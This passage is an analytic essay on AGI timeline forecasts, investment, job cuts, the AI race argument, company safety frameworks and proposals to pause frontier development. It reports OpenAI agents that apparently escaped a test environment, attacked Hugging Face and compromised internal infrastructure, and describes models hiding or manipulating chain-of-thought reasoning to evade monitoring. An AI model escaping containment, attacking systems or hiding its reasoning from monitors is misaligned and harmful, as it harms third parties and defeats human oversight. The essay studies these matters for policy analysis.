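The chip industry turned this observation into a schedule. As Sarma and colleagues describe, the Semiconductor Industry Association used Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate research and investment. A company that makes machines for chip factories has to start designing them years before anyone can use them. If it expects chips to follow the schedule, it knows what to design, and its customers get the machines they need to keep to the schedule.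 Moore himself said that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies know they will fall behind if they do not keep up with it.

Sarma and colleagues think shared AGI timelines could similarly help to coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation. But Moore's law predicted the number of transistors on a chip, which anyone could count. If that number was supposed to double every two years, an engineer could check after four years whether it had quadrupled and, if not, how far behind the industry was. Nobody can say whether a company that has promised AGI by 2029 is halfway there, because progress towards AGI has no agreed unit and people dispute what would count as success.

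Moore was also extending a trend in products that companies already sold, whereas AGI is a threshold that no company has crossed. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's pretraining loss are closer to Moore's law, since both have a unit and researchers can measure them for each new model. Pachocki's expectation of new abilities at a particular loss resembles an entry in a roadmap. But a company could keep to such a schedule and still not reach AGI. It might also improve its scores without improving the abilities they are meant to measure.

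Even a good schedule cannot overcome physical limits. The computer industry had strong reasons to keep raising processor clock speeds, but after rising for decades they levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips produced too much heat.

### Is AGI "deep hype"?

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI promises have lasted because nobody can refute them. Ordinary hype follows a new product and fades when the product disappoints. In "deep hype", people promise to transform civilisation at an undefined future time. Nobody can check such a promise now, so investment and attention can continue for much longer.

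Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain AGI hype. Four concern the technology: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Vagueness protects a promise because its supporters can replace one failed application with another. He contrasts AGI with insulin, whose narrow purpose would have made failure much harder to recover from. He adds that company leaders present AGI as near enough to require investment now, but distant enough that nobody can hold them to account.

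The predictions Belsunces Gonçalves cites only partly fit this description. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few" means two to five, that is any time from spring 2030 to mid-2038. Amodei's prediction of powerful AI as early as 2026, or much later, is also almost impossible to refute. But Legg's prediction of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 has a date and a probability. Belsunces Gonçalves says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles, but he does not compare the dates with funding rounds, and Legg's date had not moved for over a decade.

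OpenAI's targets for an automated intern and researcher are also hard to reconcile with the argument that the promised future is undefined. When the intern deadline came, OpenAI had to publish evidence that outsiders could criticise. But OpenAI defined success loosely, which supports part of the argument, because a company can claim to have met almost any deadline if it leaves the threshold vague.

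The results of 2026 are a bigger problem for the theory. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that deep hype often attracts investment without delivering tangible progress, and that AGI is not technically feasible. Since then, OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and AI has become far better at real freelance projects. The money has clearly paid for substantial progress, though this does not prove that AGI will arrive by 2030.

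A weaker version of the theory fits better, in which events can refute individual dates but people keep making the overall promise. Musk's 2025 deadline passed, and the industry went on promising AGI. This is partly reasonable, since one person's missed date is little evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2030. It becomes a problem when people never lower their confidence, however many dates pass.

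### AGI as the argument that ends other arguments

The AI Now Institute makes a different criticism, which does not depend on AGI being impossible. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because supporters can justify almost any present expense or harm by pointing to a nearly unlimited expected benefit. For example, Eric Schmidt dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people are not organised to solve climate change and AGI has the best chance of doing so.

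Politicians may also adopt the dates companies predict for AGI. The European Commission's president told a budget conference in May 2025 that AI might approach human reasoning within a year. According to AI Now, talk of an inevitable race to AGI gives governments an excuse not to deal with the effects of existing AI. It also sustains investment in large-scale computing, which benefits the few companies that control it. Technical experts gain authority over areas they know little about, while workers such as nurses have less say in how their employers use AI.

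This is a good criticism of arguments like Schmidt's. AI Now notes that past promises of technological solutions at least had to explain how the technology would solve the problem. Someone who wants to build a data centre for the sake of the climate should likewise explain how AGI would cut emissions, since better science alone would not get power lines built or persuade voters to accept a carbon tax. They should also explain how likely AGI is to cut emissions and whether the plan still makes sense if AGI arrives in 2045.

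But a near date can be a legitimate reason to change priorities. If AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within three years, a government would be right to reconsider a 20-year plan for training accountants. AI Now also argues that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have created, which is hard to defend after the mathematical discoveries of 2026. Its strongest criticism is of people who use the promise of AGI to avoid weighing costs and benefits, but its assumption that AGI must be far away is weak.

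### Do company leaders believe their own dates?

Many company leaders probably believe their own forecasts. Legg published his 2028 forecast in 2011, when language models had almost no commercial value. He had recently co-founded DeepMind and needed investors, but the public was sceptical, so he had little reason to name such a precise date and then keep to it.

Evidence can separate belief from marketing only if a sincere leader would be much more likely to produce it than an insincere one. Optimistic interviews don't help, because both would give them. Staff surveys are somewhat better, since employees have less reason to impress investors. Anthropic's survey suggests that optimism there extends beyond executives, but many employees of AI companies own shares, and Anthropic published the results itself. An outside organisation could learn more by asking staff anonymously how likely their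 company is to reach AGI by the date it has given.

Costly bets are also harder to fake, but only if they pay off when the stated forecast is right and lose money otherwise. Anthropic's contracts don't meet this condition, because rapid growth would cover them without AGI. The company's cautious planning does not show that Amodei is insincere either, because a person can sincerely think AGI is likely by 2029 and still avoid spending that could bankrupt the company if AGI arrived in 2031.

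Companies can be sued for misleading statements to investors, which makes exaggeration riskier. US law gives listed companies some protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, if the forecasts came with suitable warnings. This protection covers much of what Zuckerberg says on Meta's earnings calls. It does not apply to an initial public offering, so Anthropic had to be more careful in its prospectus, where it told investors that it expected its growth rate to decline. Lawyers fill prospectuses with warnings to prevent lawsuits, so a cautious passage does not prove that executives have private doubts.

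Internal documents would be even more useful. The contract made public in Musk's lawsuit shows that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2019 on who would own what if AGI arrived. This is evidence that they considered AGI possible, though companies also write contracts to cover events they think unlikely.

The evidence that leaders of AI companies sincerely believe in rapid progress is stronger than the evidence that they are confident in any particular year. Commercial pressure can still shape sincere forecasts. If investors prefer optimistic founders, the people who run large AI companies will tend to be optimists, even if none of them exaggerates. Whether they believe their forecasts also makes no difference to how many chips they can buy with the money they raise.

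### Why investment is weak evidence for a date

Investors often treat AI spending as evidence that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues call this the "market weight signal", because companies with their own money at risk are making an implicit forecast. They compare the current boom with the 1980s, when the most ambitious AI project, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. At the time of their comparison, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, about 600 times what Cyc received in the whole decade.

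But the companies that invest the most often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending does not independently confirm what their leaders say. Suppose an investor gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. A chief executive then predicts that it will, and the investor thinks this prediction is twice as likely if AGI is near than if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33%. If the company then spends billions and the investor doubles the odds again, the probability reaches 50%. But if the spending follows from the executive's same belief, it adds no new information, and the investor should stay at 33%.

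Decisions by four companies may all rest on a single forecast, so the same belief can be counted several times. For example, an AI company orders computing capacity, a cloud company builds to supply it, a chip company expands to fill the cloud company's orders, and a bank lends because demand looks strong.

Sarma and colleagues give two further reasons for caution about treating investment as evidence that AGI is close. Companies may invest more because they fear a rival than because they expect AGI soon, and the largest ones may have few other attractive uses for so much money. Yet Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal, and say that their ratings reflect each signal's consistency and independence. The high rating seems at odds with their own warning that forecasts and investment reinforce each other.

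Investment can make early AGI more likely even when it reveals little about what the investors know. A $100 billion data centre allows larger experiments whether or not its owner had good reasons to build it. Forecasters should count the extra computing power as a cause of progress, but not count the decision to buy it as another expert opinion. What customers pay for work that AI does today is more independent evidence, although some customers also buy AI because of what they expect it to do later.

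### Job cuts in anticipation of AI

A forecast about jobs is easier to fulfil than a forecast about what AI can do. If managers stop hiring junior staff because they expect AI to replace them, the number of junior jobs falls even if AI never learns to do the work.

Estimates of how many employers are cutting jobs because of AI vary widely with the question asked. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that only 9% of the chief executives of large American companies surveyed by the consultancy KPMG planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments, while 55% expected AI to make them hire more. But Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports that 99% of chief executives surveyed by the consultancy Mercer expected AI and automation to cause at least some workforce reduction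 within two years. Mercer's figure covers a longer period, includes even the smallest cut, and measures expectations rather than plans.

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 748 financial executives, mostly at small and medium-sized American firms, to quantify changes due specifically to AI (*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, 2026). Weighted to represent the economy, the answers implied that AI would reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Large companies expected cuts, while small ones expected modest growth.

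On average, the executives thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. The changes they reported in revenue and employment implied gains of only about 0.8% in high-skill services such as finance and 0.4% in most other sectors. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue may take time to catch up. John Graham, one of the researchers, said in Fortune (2026) that the gains were so far more of a wish than a fact. A company that cuts jobs based on the gains its managers perceive could therefore cut too many.

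Employers have already overestimated AI's effect on jobs at least once. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce head count at their organisations within a year. In 2026 only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). Even so, 39% now expect a reduction over the next year. If the same proportion of these expectations came true, about 17% of organisations would cut jobs. This estimate is rough, because the respondents may differ from year to year and AI has improved a great deal.

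Some employers also blame AI for decisions they made for other reasons. People Matters (2026) describes a survey in which 59% of companies admitted presenting layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven, at least to some extent. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced any roles, while 45% said it had partly reduced their need for new staff. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, similarly reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in jobs that companies combine or leave unfilled than in layoffs. This makes cuts made in anticipation of AI hard to count, because a job that is never advertised doesn't show up as a layoff.

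*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), which uses a survey by the German economic research institute ZEW, finds that 41.9% of firms with sustained revenue declines expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of other firms. Struggling firms may have more reason to replace staff with AI, or they may find it more comfortable to attribute hiring cuts to AI than to falling sales.

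The link between AI and layoffs does seem to be growing in some industries. Among Israeli high-tech companies planning layoffs, the share that said AI substantially affected those plans rose from 29% in December 2025 to 50% in June 2026, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *High Tech Employment Survey* (2026). But the share of companies that had hired people because of AI also rose, from 3% to 10%.

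None of these surveys shows whether a change in expectations causes job cuts. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) tested this with a randomised experiment among German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They asked employers what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could do. They then showed randomly chosen groups a government research institute's estimates, which were as high as 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers.

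Employers who saw the estimates came to believe that more of the work could be automated, especially that of clerks. They also expected higher revenue and profits, and planned more training. But they did not change their plans to hire or dismiss staff, and online job advertisements showed no change either. This is good evidence that employers do not automatically cut jobs when they expect more automation. The setting may explain part of the result, because German tax firms had long struggled to find clerks and, with largely fixed fees, could earn more by serving more clients. The estimates also concerned existing technology, and employers might react differently to a credible date for AGI.

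Employers that cut jobs early may not get the gains they expected. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion (Angelo, 2026). About 80% reported workforce reductions, but these companies did not earn higher returns on their investment. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) suggest a reason. They compared AI investments and layoff announcements with company finances and millions of employee reviews, and found that layoffs made employees more hostile to AI and that this hostility was associated with smaller productivity gains. The layoffs may not be the whole cause, because companies in trouble may be more likely both to lay off staff and to use AI badly. But if the researchers are right, laying off staff in the expectation that AI will replace them makes that replacement harder.

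## Does a near date justify taking more safety risk?

An employer who cuts jobs too early mostly harms the firm and its staff. An AI company that neglects safety because it expects AGI soon could harm people who have never used its products. Yet several executives who warn of such harm also argue that their companies have to keep moving fast. Their reasoning, often called the race argument, has three premises:

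1. AGI is coming soon, whoever builds it.
2. The outcome will be safer if a more careful developer is at the front.
3. A developer can stay at the front only by moving fast.

If all three are true, a careful company should move faster and accept more risk than it would without rivals. Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy in similar terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore set out to show that a careful company can also succeed commercially, so that rivals would compete on safety in a "race to the top". OpenAI reasoned similarly. According to Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, it sought far more computing power than it first planned because its leaders saw no other way to influence the effects of AGI.

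### Would AGI arrive anyway?

If one company stopped, AGI would probably still arrive, because several others have the money, chips and methods to continue. It might arrive a little later, since competitors speed each other up. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, a forum comment, says that Anthropic does shorten timelines "at least a little", though not by much.

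The claim that AGI is coming anyway is much weaker when applied to the leading companies as a group. If they all slowed down, AGI would come later, by an amount that depends on how far behind the next developers are. The claim is therefore a reason for one company not to stop alone, but not a reason to oppose a rule that would slow all of them.

### Does a careful developer make the outcome safer?

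A careful company at the frontier of AI can test safety methods on the most capable models and show rivals that customers will still buy from it. It can also set precedents. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

But another strong competitor also makes everyone else hurry. As the forum comment points out, even a company that doesn't care about catastrophe has ordinary reasons to delay a product, such as fixing bugs and security holes, but it will leave more of them unfixed if a rival might launch first.

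Suppose there is a 20% chance of disaster if only careless companies race. A careful company joins them, with a 30% chance of finishing first and a 10% risk of disaster if it does. If its arrival changes the risk at the other companies to d, the overall risk is:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × d

This is below 20% only if d is less than 24.3%. If competition also forces the careful company to hurry, raising its own risk to 15%, d must be below 22.1%. The careful company therefore does more harm than good if it makes its rivals even slightly more reckless. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a company's own estimate is weak evidence because the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

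### Does staying at the front require speed?

Pachocki says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he thinks it is the only way to remain at the frontier. That may be true over several years, but a short delay sets a company back much less than a long one. If time horizons double every four months, a company six weeks behind its rivals has a horizon about 21% shorter than theirs. A company a year behind has one an eighth as long.

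OpenAI's experience in 2026 fits this. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer and restricted work on its Astra model in August, yet still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that people greeted the model as a "generational leap". The need to stay at the front is a poor reason to refuse a few more weeks of testing, though it is a good reason not to stop alone for a year.

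### What if AGI is ten years further away?

Suppose researchers need six more years to learn how to control AGI reliably. They will be three years late if it arrives in three years, but will have seven years to spare if it arrives in 13. With the later date, a company that pauses for a year would also have 12 years to catch up instead of two. And whoever leads in 2026 may not be leading in 2039, so taking risks to protect the lead now would give it little influence over the outcome. The case for accepting extra risk is therefore much weaker with a later date, even though somebody is more likely to build AGI eventually.

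A near date makes it worse for a company to fall behind, but it also leaves less time to make AGI safe. A lead makes the outcome safer only if the company is willing to give it up, for example by testing a model for three months while its rivals catch up, instead of always using the time to build the next model.

Some dangers do not depend on when AGI arrives. The OpenAI agents that attacked another company in the summer of 2026 were not AGI under most definitions, and OpenAI needed better safeguards for them no matter how far away AGI was.

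### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety n teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

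A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, all of them choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when s × e / µ = 1/n, which gives:

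s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Extra competitors lower safety because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks. Safety rises with µ because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.2 and the runner-up 0.9. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to set its own at s − 0.3 or lower to overtake. Winning is then worth at most s − 0.3 to the runner-up, and losing is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore won't try to overtake as long as s × e is no more than 0.3. At full enmity (e = 1), the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.3 without being overtaken, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the limit is 0.6 and the chance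 falls to 40%.

The table shows the chance of disaster given by the formulas for teams with full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 1.5, averaged over all possible capabilities.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only their own | 50% | 75% |
| Everybody's | 52% | 75% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak will cut safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut safety to stay ahead. Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%.

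The model does not include dates, but a near date plausibly has the same effect as a lower µ. With little time left, a company can't get far ahead through better research, so skipping a month of tests matters more. Halving µ to 0.75 raises the risk for two uninformed teams from 25% to 63%.

Unlike these teams, real companies do not know how much risk a given shortcut adds, they make many decisions instead of one, and they can cause serious harm without winning anything. The result about knowledge also implies that outside assessments and published research metrics could make companies race harder by showing them how close their rivals are. But rivals can hardly agree to slow down unless each can check on the others, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy hinders such agreements.

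### Competitor clauses in safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that specifies which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous capability. All three frameworks include an exception or condition that depends on what rival companies do.

| Framework | What the company may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Not adopt the framework's protocols | Other developers do not adopt similar ones |
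| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2025 versions | Lower its required safeguards | A rival reaches, or is about to reach, a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Keep developing instead of pausing | Its leaders do not think both that Anthropic is ahead and that the danger is "material" |

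OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company says that before adjusting its safeguards, it would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment, but did not say what would happen to this clause.

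Anthropic has changed its position the most. *The pause Anthropic deleted* says the company had earlier made an unconditional promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. This slightly overstates the promise, because a footnote already contained the exception in the table. Still, version 3.0 changed pausing from the rule to the exception. Anthropic's stated reason is that one developer pausing while less careful ones continued "could result in a world that is less safe".

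That reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If a rival has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, a terrorist can use that one, so a second such model adds less risk. But if the danger is that a company loses control of its own AI, a second poorly controlled system adds a second chance of disaster. And if every company adopted the new rule and each thought another was ahead, none would pause, however dangerous their models became.

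### OpenAI's training pause

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and expanded its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected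 to stop the activity. OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

On August 7 the company found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework, and restricted work on it further. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

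By these figures, total use fell by only roughly 2%. If Astra-class models had been using 100 units, their use fell by 59 and the other models' use rose by about 50. Since that rise was 17.2%, the other models had been using about 293 units. The total therefore fell from 393 units to 384.

This is only one week of data from one company, but it is useful evidence about what a pause does. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers moving their work to other models. The restrictions may well have reduced the immediate danger, because those models had not triggered the same alarm. But they hardly reduced the amount of training and experimentation, and what researchers learn from weaker models can help them build the next strong one. Slowing AI progress as a whole would require limits on computing power or research, not just on particular models. OpenAI similarly concludes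 that discussions about pace should cover how companies use the computing power that restrictions free up.

### Pachocki's case for both speed and restraint

Pachocki published his essay on September 6, the day OpenAI announced its automated research intern. He thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks companies have only a short time to secure critical systems with the best models available. He expects that people will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new protections. He adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

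Pachocki also explains why moving fast is getting more dangerous. OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out while working. It avoids training the models on how this reasoning looks, so that they have no incentive to hide bad intentions there. But this method is becoming less reliable, because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages that OpenAI does have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any out. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

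Kahn calls the defence argument circular because its remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. It is not circular if attackers will get stronger AI whatever OpenAI does, since defenders will then need it too. But this again assumes that stronger AI is coming anyway. If all the leading companies slowed down together, attackers who depend on their models would also have to wait. Securing critical systems now, the most urgent part of the argument, requires using existing models but not training smarter ones.

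Pachocki says OpenAI has to pursue automated research to stay at the frontier, but he does not think that greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the research community as a whole. These views are consistent, and Armstrong and colleagues modelled the same problem. Each team does what is best for it given what the others are doing, and all of them end up taking more risk than they would like.

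### Anthropic's position on pacing

In June 2026, Anthropic's policy head Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark made a similar case in the company's *When AI builds itself*. 杨's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发* reports that they thought slowing AI development worldwide would probably be good and wanted a verifiable agreement. They compared this to a nuclear arms treaty but considered it harder, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and anyone who continued while others paused could take the lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did so too.

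By September Amodei had gone further, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Altman and Musk responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a company that chooses to slow down can later choose to speed up again.

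Anthropic's prospectus gave investors a more cautious version in October. According to Mowshowitz, it says the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop of recursive self-improvement, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

In the same document, Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to make its successors safe. Anthropic also warned that its ability to measure alignment may decline, and that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Prospectuses are usually cautious, but few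 warn of human extinction, and Anthropic plans to accelerate the technology that might cause it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law does not oblige it to put profit first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people it affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The pressure to keep up comes from competition and the money it needs for chips.

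On November 30 Anthropic slowed down slightly on its own. The Straits Times reports that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. Meanwhile, it moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The number of issues suggests even a short delay can be useful, although it does not show how serious they were.

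Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. This has little effect while each generation takes many months, but if each generation helps build the next, the wait limits development to 26 generations a year. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, which would allow only four to six generations a year. The Straits Times sees the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei said Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

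These steps show that Anthropic does not make every delay conditional on what its rivals do. But the steps are small compared with the slowdown Amodei says the world needs, and he wants legislation to bring that slowdown about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it, and he rejects the view that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

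### The case for a pause or binding limits

If each company would slow down only when the others do, an outside authority could solve the problem by slowing all of them at once. Many of the people building AI want governments to prepare for this. In July 2026 employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece 2026). akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on July 28, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Pachocki signed it. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It did not ask for an immediate pause.

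Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that safe development requires three things: progress on safety, ways to evaluate risk, and the ability to hold back AI's capabilities. These depend on each other, because a test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if nobody can then stop development.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its plan would put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more competitors and more knowledge of rivals usually make a race more dangerous. Requiring transparency and spreading power could therefore backfire unless the limits on research are binding.

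The main drawback of a delay is that people would wait longer for AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean six million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, according to Nolan. For anyone who accepts even a small part of that estimate, the case for a pause depends mainly on whether it would make AI safer.

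There are several reasons to doubt that it would:

- Some developers might cheat or refuse to take part. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the huge computing infrastructure behind AI complicates any attempt to monitor a slowdown. Large data centres are hard to hide, but inspectors would also have to know what the chips inside are doing.
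- If companies kept buying chips during the pause, they could make a sudden leap when it ended. At the recent rate of growth, they would have about three times as much computing power after a year.
- A body powerful enough to enforce a worldwide pause could abuse that power or refuse to give it up.
- Rules written with the leading companies' help could protect them from competitors. 杨 reports that David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking this.

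The first two problems are reasons to include chips and inspections in any agreement, and a time limit would reduce the danger of abuse. None of the four problems means that the leading companies should continue at full speed in the meantime. But they make a long worldwide pause much harder to achieve than a few weeks' delay at one company. A badly enforced pause could also put the least careful developer ahead.

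## How have governments acted on near-term forecasts?

Governments can slow every AI developer at once, which no single company can do. They can also spend public money on AI, relax AI rules or build power stations for it, and politicians have defended such decisions by pointing to approaching AGI or a race to build it. A politician who mentions a forecast has not necessarily acted on it. The evidence that a forecast led to a decision is stronger if the forecast came first, if officials used it in their own planning, and if a later predicted date would have led them to choose differently. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because they cannot learn from an event's probability whether a given policy would change it.

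### Von der Leyen's claim about human reasoning

On May 20, 2025, President von der Leyen of the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws and budget, said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (von der Leyen, 2025).

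The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence under freedom of information rules. The Commission eventually supplied statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia (Combs, 2025, *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*). All three led companies that stood to gain if governments and investors expected rapid progress. The council also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that a Commission reply to a request for documents contained at least one link generated by ChatGPT (RTÉ, *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*).

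On November 10, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025) reproduces their letter, which called the claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' words as marketing. Within a week, more than 200 people had signed it. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, but meant that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that planners should prepare for different scenarios (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*).

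In this reply, the spokesperson partly backed away from von der Leyen's statement without strictly contradicting it, since "approach human reasoning" is vaguer than "human-level AI". But von der Leyen had told her audience what the Commission expected and when, without giving a range or probability. If the Commission relied on Amodei's best-known date, 2026, it also changed his meaning, because he had given that as the earliest year for powerful AI, not the expected one.

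Later events have supported the claim better than its sources did. In September 2026, within the year von der Leyen named, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but it still didn't meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff, and it did worse than professionals on most freelance projects. AI had therefore passed human reasoning in some fields and was approaching it in others, but it was not yet as dependable as an ordinary employee.

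The scientists were right that the views of three chief executives are a poor basis for an official forecast. The largest survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate for when machines would beat people at every task was 2047, would have been a better basis, but using it would have left the Commission much less prepared for what happened in mathematics.

### What the claim did for the EU budget

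Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and she said officials allocate 90% of the money at the start. The flexible part had been less than 4%. AI was her first example of something planners could not have foreseen, followed by storms, floods and heatwaves. Earlier in the speech, she had described how the EU improvised during the pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

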